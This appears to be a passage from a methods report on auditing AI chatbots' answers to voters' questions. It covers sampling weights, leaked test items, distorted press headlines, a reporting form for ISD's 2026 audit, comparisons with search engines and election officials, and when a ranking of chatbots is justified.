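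Two people should score the pilot responses independently. If they disagree about an item, the auditor should rewrite its answer key until it resolves the disagreement, since a majority vote would only hide the ambiguity. Some items may have no defensible key, for example because two counties interpret the same statute differently. The auditor has to drop these items but should count them. If they make up 10% of the draw, the final error rate leaves out a tenth of voters' questions.

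### Informative items and representative items

A test built for high Fisher information contains many questions that a system has about an even chance of answering correctly, but voters don't choose their questions that way. The following table gives invented figures for one chatbot:

| Complexity | Rule | Answerable as asked | Share of voters' questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unchanged | Yes | 45% | 5% |
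| Low | Unchanged | No | 25% | 10% |
| Low | Changed | Yes | 5% | 15% |
| Low | Changed | No | 3% | 25% |
| High | Unchanged | Yes | 10% | 20% |
| High | Unchanged | No | 8% | 30% |
| High | Changed | Yes | 2% | 45% |
| High | Changed | No | 2% | 50% |

The last two rows are the most informative about this chatbot, but they cover just 4% of voters' questions. A test built only from them would give an error rate of about 48%. The blueprint, with 30 items in every cell, gives the same chatbot a raw error rate of 25%. Weighting each cell by its share of voters' questions gives 13%, the only one of the three figures that describes voters' experience.

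A purely representative test has the opposite weakness. If the auditor drew 240 questions in proportion to what voters ask, 108 would fall in the first row and about five in each of the last two. The error rate would be sound, but the test would have too few questions about complicated, changed rules to show what causes the errors.

Sampling weights let the auditor get both from the blueprint. Each item's weight is its cell's share divided by 30, so an item in the first row counts for 1.5% of the total and one in the last row for 0.07%. This works only because the auditor drew the items at random within each cell and knows the shares. Even if all six responses to an item always agreed, the weighted error rate would have a margin of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for 240 questions drawn at random from the whole list. This small loss of precision is worth accepting because the blueprint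 also lets the auditor compare the cells.

The comparisons are less precise than the overall rate. In the table, changed rules raise the error rate by an average of 17.5 points, with a margin of error of up to about 10 points. Missing facts raise it by 7.5 points with the same margin, so that increase could be due to chance. A single cell of 30 items can have a margin of 18 points, which is too wide to present any one cell's result as a headline finding.

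The shares are uncertain because they come from hotlines and help desks, so the auditor should recalculate the error rate with other plausible values. If changed rules made up 24% of voters' questions instead of 12%, the weighted error rate would rise from 13% to 15%. If a reasonable change in the shares moved the rate much more than that, the auditor would have to publish a range.

Some useful questions can't be drawn at random. In a matched pair, the auditor chooses one question for its similarity to the other, and in an adaptive test, the questions are chosen to suit each chatbot. These questions belong in a diagnostic supplement of perhaps 60 items, reported separately and excluded from the headline error rate. With the same number of phrasings and runs per item, the supplement would add 360 responses, or 18 hours, per system.

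The supplement can also fill gaps in difficulty, which rerunning the existing questions can't make up for. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that rewrites existing questions to fit such gaps. Adding three rewritten questions to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

To save scoring time, the auditor can stop the adaptive part once the ability estimate is precise enough. When Hofmann and colleagues tried this on a language model during its training, the test needed about 20 questions at the start and more than 80 midway, so a fixed number would have been too many at the start or too few midway.

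### Leaks and expired questions

ISD printed its questions in an appendix, which lets other researchers check and repeat the work. But once a question is public, a developer can correct that one answer without improving the rest. A chatbot that searches the web may also find the published question and its reference answer, even without new training.

After an audit, the auditor can publish half the items in each cell and keep the other half hidden in reserve. Suppose that by the next audit, accuracy rises from 80% to 92% on the published half and from 80% to 84% on the reserve. About 4 points of the gain on the published half are then general improvement, and the other 8 probably come from leaks or corrections to particular answers. The corrections help voters who ask those questions, but the 92% would overstate how well the chatbot handles other questions.

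Mistakes in a published answer key can also help show whether a system has seen the key, since it otherwise has little reason to agree with a wrong answer. Land and Bikel looked at reward models, which score other models' answers, and found one that agreed with wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They couldn't tell whether it had accidentally trained on the test questions or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. An election auditor who finds an old mistake in a published key can look for chatbots that repeat it. Planting a false deadline would be a bad idea because it could mislead voters.

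For the hidden half of the question set, an auditor can publish each question's cell and every system's result on it while withholding the wording. Others can then recalculate the weighted error rate.

Every item also needs an expiry date, taken from its answer key. When an item expires, the auditor replaces it with a new random draw from the same cell, which keeps the weights valid. Items can also move between cells. Minnesota's rule about who can witness an absentee ballot changed in 2024, before that year's presidential election, so it would count as unchanged in an audit of the 2028 election.

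The auditor should keep about 20 items from the reserve fixed as anchors. These should test rules that rarely change and range from easy to hard. The auditor still has to confirm each anchor's answer key before every audit. Developers can see the questions that auditors send to their systems, so no anchor stays secret indefinitely. Replacing five anchors at a time leaves 15 to link each audit to the one before.

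### A test of 50 items

A local newsroom or civic group can't run 1,440 responses per chatbot. With 50 items, it should narrow the claim to one state and drop the second phrasing and most of the repeated runs. Scoring 50 responses takes two and a half hours per chatbot, or 15 hours for six, while researching the answer keys takes 50 hours at an hour each. Although this research takes the most time, it is the last thing the group should cut, because an error in one key would shift the result by two percentage points or more for every chatbot scored wrongly as a result.

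Thirty of the items should be a random draw from that state's questions, in proportion to how often voters ask them. If a chatbot gets four of the 30 wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 5% to 30%. A sample this size is enough to identify a very poor chatbot but not to rank two decent ones. The other 20 could be anchor items from a larger audit, so that the group could place its results on a scale others have already estimated. Until election auditors agree on such a set, a reasonable substitute is ten matched pairs, each with one question about a rule that changed recently and one about a rule that didn't. Ten pairs are enough to detect only a large recency effect, but the group can also use them to show the local election office which of its recent changes the chatbots have missed.

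## Reporting the results

Even a 50-item test produces more figures than a news story has room for, so the auditor has to decide which one to put first and what to print beside it.

### The case for one number

There are good reasons to lead with a single percentage. People can remember and repeat one number, and few will read a table of caveats. Publicity also puts pressure on companies. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that after the Washington Post contacted companies about errors in AI-written voter guides, Amazon said it had found the cause and paused Alexa's ability to write them. OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT responded. Specific mistakes may have mattered more than percentages here, since the Post could show that Alexa had wrongly put Senator Chuck Schumer's seat on the 2026 ballot.

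An auditor could also wait for firmer statistics. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers who study chatbots' answers about elections said it was too early for definitive conclusions about accuracy. They still advised voters to be wary of treating AI as neutral.

But if an auditor doesn't choose a number, someone else will. The web page where de la Fuente and colleagues announced ISD's audit gives no error rate, but their report opens its key findings with 29%, and the press used that figure.

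### From report to headline

The summary above Nix's article in TIME mentions Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, then says that nearly a third of "their voting answers" were incomplete or outdated. That claim is based on a figure of 29% for six models, and the three named models averaged about 21%. The 29% also includes 6 percentage points for inaccurate answers. Incomplete and outdated answers alone come to 22%. Rounding to "nearly a third" and naming those three models make the result sound worse than it was, while leaving out "inaccurate" makes it sound milder.

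Forum AI's 90% figure changed more when it was reported. Bloomberg Law printed the original claim, that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". The full title of the Anchor Change newsletter article *Voters are using AI to fact-check* includes the claim that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time". About 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so the title's figure is about two and a half times the actual error rate. The newsletter's author is one of Forum AI's experts, and the article's first sentence describes the 90% correctly.

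The same article reports that the think tank Demos found misinformation in AI answers to 34% of its questions about Scottish constituencies. This figure is more comparable to the 36% than to the 90%, though even the 34% and 36% come from different tests. Comparing it with the 90% would suggest that chatbots did far worse on US elections. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* then presented the 90% as a prediction about any midterm question, but it could be one only if people's questions resembled Forum AI's.

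The line under Wilkins's headline in Futurism reports a "nearly 48-percent error rate", but that figure was the share of the Washington Post's guides that named no congressional district. Only about 11% named the wrong district, so the line overstates the share of wrong answers more than fourfold. Wilkins's text describes the 48% correctly, but not until the fourth paragraph.

Other articles combine separate studies. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) gives results from a test of 200 queries published more than a year earlier, states that they "have not improved", and cites Forum AI's study. Forum AI used different questions and a different scoring rule, so its results can't show whether the older figures have improved.

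Two accurate headlines about the same study can leave opposite impressions. The States United Democracy Center's press release, *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, led with missing referrals and incomplete answers. CyberScoop led with the improvement in *AI is getting better at election facts*, although it told voters in the rest of the headline not to rely on AI.

In the TIME, Anchor Change and Futurism cases, the writer kept the percentage, or something close to it, but changed what it counted. An auditor can guard against this by choosing a figure with a short, exact description, such as "outdated or false", which fits in a headline. Writers soon shorten a description like "failed on at least one of several criteria" to "wrong". Before publishing, the auditor should reduce the finding to the number and three or four words, and check that this short version is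 still true.

### A reporting form, filled in for ISD's audit

The headline figure should come with a one-page form that shows how it was produced. The table below lists the form's entries, with values for the English half of ISD's test taken from the report by de la Fuente and colleagues.

| Field | ISD's English test | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro through developer interfaces; Muse Spark in the Meta AI chatbot | Results for the first five in the apps voters use |
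| Test dates | Mid-June 2026 | The exact days |
| Search setting | On, with a location in the right state and no earlier conversation | How often each model searched |
| Question population and weights | 15 questions for each of ten states, picked partly for changed or disputed rules; all questions count equally | How often voters ask each question |
| Scoring rule | Complete, incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, judged against answers written beforehand | How often two analysts agreed |
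| Coverage | At least 99%, if only outright refusals count as abstentions | The number of responses that only referred the voter elsewhere |
| Selective error rate | About 12% outdated or inaccurate | A rate that leaves out those referrals |
| Errors that could cost a vote | Cannot be filled in | A severity grade for each response |
| Results by complexity | Cannot be filled in | A complexity label for each question |
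| Results by recency | 6% of answers outdated | Separate error rates for changed and unchanged rules |
| 95% interval | Roughly 8% to 16% for the 12%, if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.4 | The actual correlation |
| Distinct questions | 150, or at most 87 if a standard question counts once for all ten states | Nothing |

The coverage figure follows from the published shares. Complete answers make up 71% and faulty ones 29%, which leaves at most 1% for refusals, allowing for rounding. The count of 87 is the seven standard questions plus eight others for each of the ten states. This still overstates the number of distinct questions, because a question about early voting appears in nine of the states.

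The most serious gap is in the row on errors that could lose someone their vote. The true figure could be below 12%, because some of the outdated or inaccurate answers were wrong only on side issues, or above 12%, because some incomplete answers left out a deadline. IFPG did report such a figure, 5.9%.

Researchers could fill several of the gaps with existing data. ISD offers the chatbot responses it collected and its codes on request, so researchers could grade the errors by severity, count the referrals, label the questions by complexity and recency, and calculate the correlation. Testing the apps would require a new audit, and most of the models now have successors. Data on how often voters ask particular questions would have to come largely from the companies.

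An honest headline from the completed rows would be:

"In a June 2026 test, six AI models gave outdated or false information in about one in eight English answers. The test covered ten states, some chosen because their voting rules were changing or disputed."

The incomplete answers, about one in six, belong in the next sentence, with an example of what they left out. If an editor cuts the opening phrase, the count is still true of the test, but readers may mistake it for a national rate. NPR avoided that risk by leaving percentages out of the headline of its story on IFPG's audit, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

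### Search engines, voter guides and election offices

One wrong answer in eight may be better or worse than what voters would get elsewhere. The chatbots would be an improvement if people who looked up the same questions with a search engine were wrong 25% of the time, but voters would do better with the search engine if that figure were 5%. None of the 2026 audits by ISD, IFPG, Forum AI, States United and the Washington Post appears to have measured how often voters would be wrong without chatbots, although States United and the experts who spoke to CyberScoop advise voters to use official sources instead.

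Randomised trials have compared what people learn from chatbots and from search. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

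Doing research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones. The combined effect was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and using a chatbot instead of search changed it by only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots could have been about a third less effective than search or 50% more effective, but a large difference is unlikely. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. In a further trial with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user made no detectable difference.

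*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of a study whose authors mostly work there, concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. Another of the study's authors works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The result is reassuring about broad political topics but offers little evidence about voting procedures. Someone who learns ten true things about mail ballots and one false deadline is better informed on average and may still lose their vote. The chatbots in the trial are also old, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so chatbots and search are less distinct than they were.

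In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found much the same in the United States with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

An experiment in California came closer to providing a baseline for official sources. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 people a quiz on measures on the November 2024 ballot. Half could consult the official voter guide online, and half could ask a chatbot that answered only from that guide. The chatbot group was 18% more accurate on questions that required reading further into the guide, and 10% faster, but it did no better on basic questions. Its members were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The advantage depended on the difficulty of the question, so an auditor should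 report separate baselines for simple and complex questions. An ordinary chatbot might do worse than this one, because it has to find the right page first.

Election officials make mistakes too. Most of the evidence concerns whether people with criminal convictions can vote, which civil-rights groups chose to study because the rules confuse people. Smith's *Ex-felons' voting rights fool officials* reports on a survey of officials in South Carolina's 46 counties. About 5% were wrong on basic eligibility questions, but an average of 48% were wrong on harder ones, such as whether someone with a felony conviction from another state can vote. A single error rate for these officials would depend on the mix of questions, as it does for chatbots.

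A single figure from a survey of officials can also combine wrong answers with abstentions. The Sentencing Project's *A Crazy-Quilt of Tiny Pieces* (2005) found that 37% of local officials interviewed in ten states either misdescribed their state's basic eligibility law or said they didn't know a central part of it. An official who admits not knowing is much less likely to mislead a voter. In Nebraska, a volunteer for the ACLU of Nebraska asked every county whether a former felon could register, and 47 of 93 gave inaccurate information. Others gave a wrong answer but later contacted the volunteer to correct it, which a chatbot doesn't do.

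These figures are too old and too narrow to compare with ISD's 12%, but the surveys' method is still useful. For a 2008 study, the ACLU and the Brennan Center analysed each state's law, wrote questions for that state, and asked every official they interviewed there the same ones. An election auditor could ask officials a sample of the chatbot questions in the same way. The auditor should also vary who asks. White, Nathan and Faller emailed more than 7,000 election officials in 48 states and found that officials treated senders with Latino names worse, so an election office may not be an equally good alternative for every voter.

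Scoring official websites against the answer key would give an error rate near zero, because the key usually comes from those sites. The audit should instead test whether voters can find and understand the right page. The auditor could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot, a search engine or the state's website, give them the same items and time limit, and score what each person would then do. Even 20 items would show whether the advice to use official sites holds for complicated rules as well as simple ones.

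### What companies replied, and what would settle it

Companies responded to the 2026 audits in different ways. According to Bot Mutiny, when NPR asked about IFPG's findings, OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of them, Microsoft and Meta gave general statements, and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, didn't respond. Schaul and Duncan report that Microsoft said it was looking into the results of the Post's test, while Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works. OpenAI added that it fixes problems when it learns of them, and Perplexity declined to comment.

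Google replied that its systems automatically check claims in AI Mode against trusted sources. In the Post's test, AI Mode had placed a Maryland address in the wrong district and listed Steny Hoyer, who is retiring, as a candidate there. Nobody outside Google can tell how often the checks work, and one error doesn't show that they rarely do. Amazon said more specifically that Alexa is designed to draw on established sources such as the Associated Press and not on AI-generated databases. Anyone with the full responses and their citations could test that claim.

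Publishing responses can also lead to corrections at the source. The Post traced one of ChatGPT's errors to a small website that listed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district. The site's owner fixed the page after hearing about the mistake.

A full release would include each question with its answer key, each response with its date and citations, and the code each scorer gave it. If the auditor failed an answer that a company considers useful, the company could then point to that answer and others could judge. A full release would also expose slips by the auditor. ISD's report gives DeepSeek's accuracy in English as 63% in one place and 64% in another, and the gap between English and Spanish as 16 points in most places but 14 in one. Its printed list has only 14 of the 15 English questions for Texas.

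In the dispute over developer interfaces, IFPG says that Claude's answers from the interface and from the website were comparable. Publishing both sets, rather than just one, would let Anthropic and others check this. A company that claims to have fixed its product should have it tested again on questions that the auditor withheld. If a company thinks the questions are not typical, it can publish anonymised counts of what its users ask about voting.

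### When a ranking is justified

An auditor should rank one chatbot above another only if both answered the same questions in the same period and were accessed the same way, and if the difference in their scores is larger than its margin of error after adjusting for the number of pairs compared. The ranking should also hold under other reasonable scoring rules and question weights.

By this test, ISD's English results support ranking GPT-5.5 and Gemini above Grok, Sonnet and DeepSeek on complete and accurate answers, but they don't support an order within either group. Muse Spark has to be left out because analysts accessed it differently. GPT-5.5 answered 89% of questions completely and accurately, Gemini 84%, and Grok, the next model, 66%. The 18-point gap between Gemini and Grok exceeds a margin of about 14 points, which allows for comparisons between all 15 pairs of models but treats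 the questions as unrelated.

The groups change in Spanish. GPT-5.5 scored 82%, far ahead of the others, while Gemini fell to between 60% and 64%, too close to Grok's 56% to rank one above the other. A single ranking for both languages would hide this from Spanish-speaking voters. Ranking the models by how many outdated answers they gave would change the order again, with DeepSeek well below Sonnet.

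Angwin and colleagues reported their 2024 result in a way other auditors could copy. They wrote that there were "no clear winners or losers" among the five models and that only GPT-4 stood out. The gap IFPG found between Claude and ChatGPT in 2026 is probably too large to be chance, but the auditors should resolve the question about the developer interface before using the gap to rank the two products.

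A ranking of AI systems by how often they name the wrong district also needs to include coverage, because otherwise a system can rank well by not answering. In the Post's results, Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but Schaul and Duncan explain that this was only because they usually named no district.
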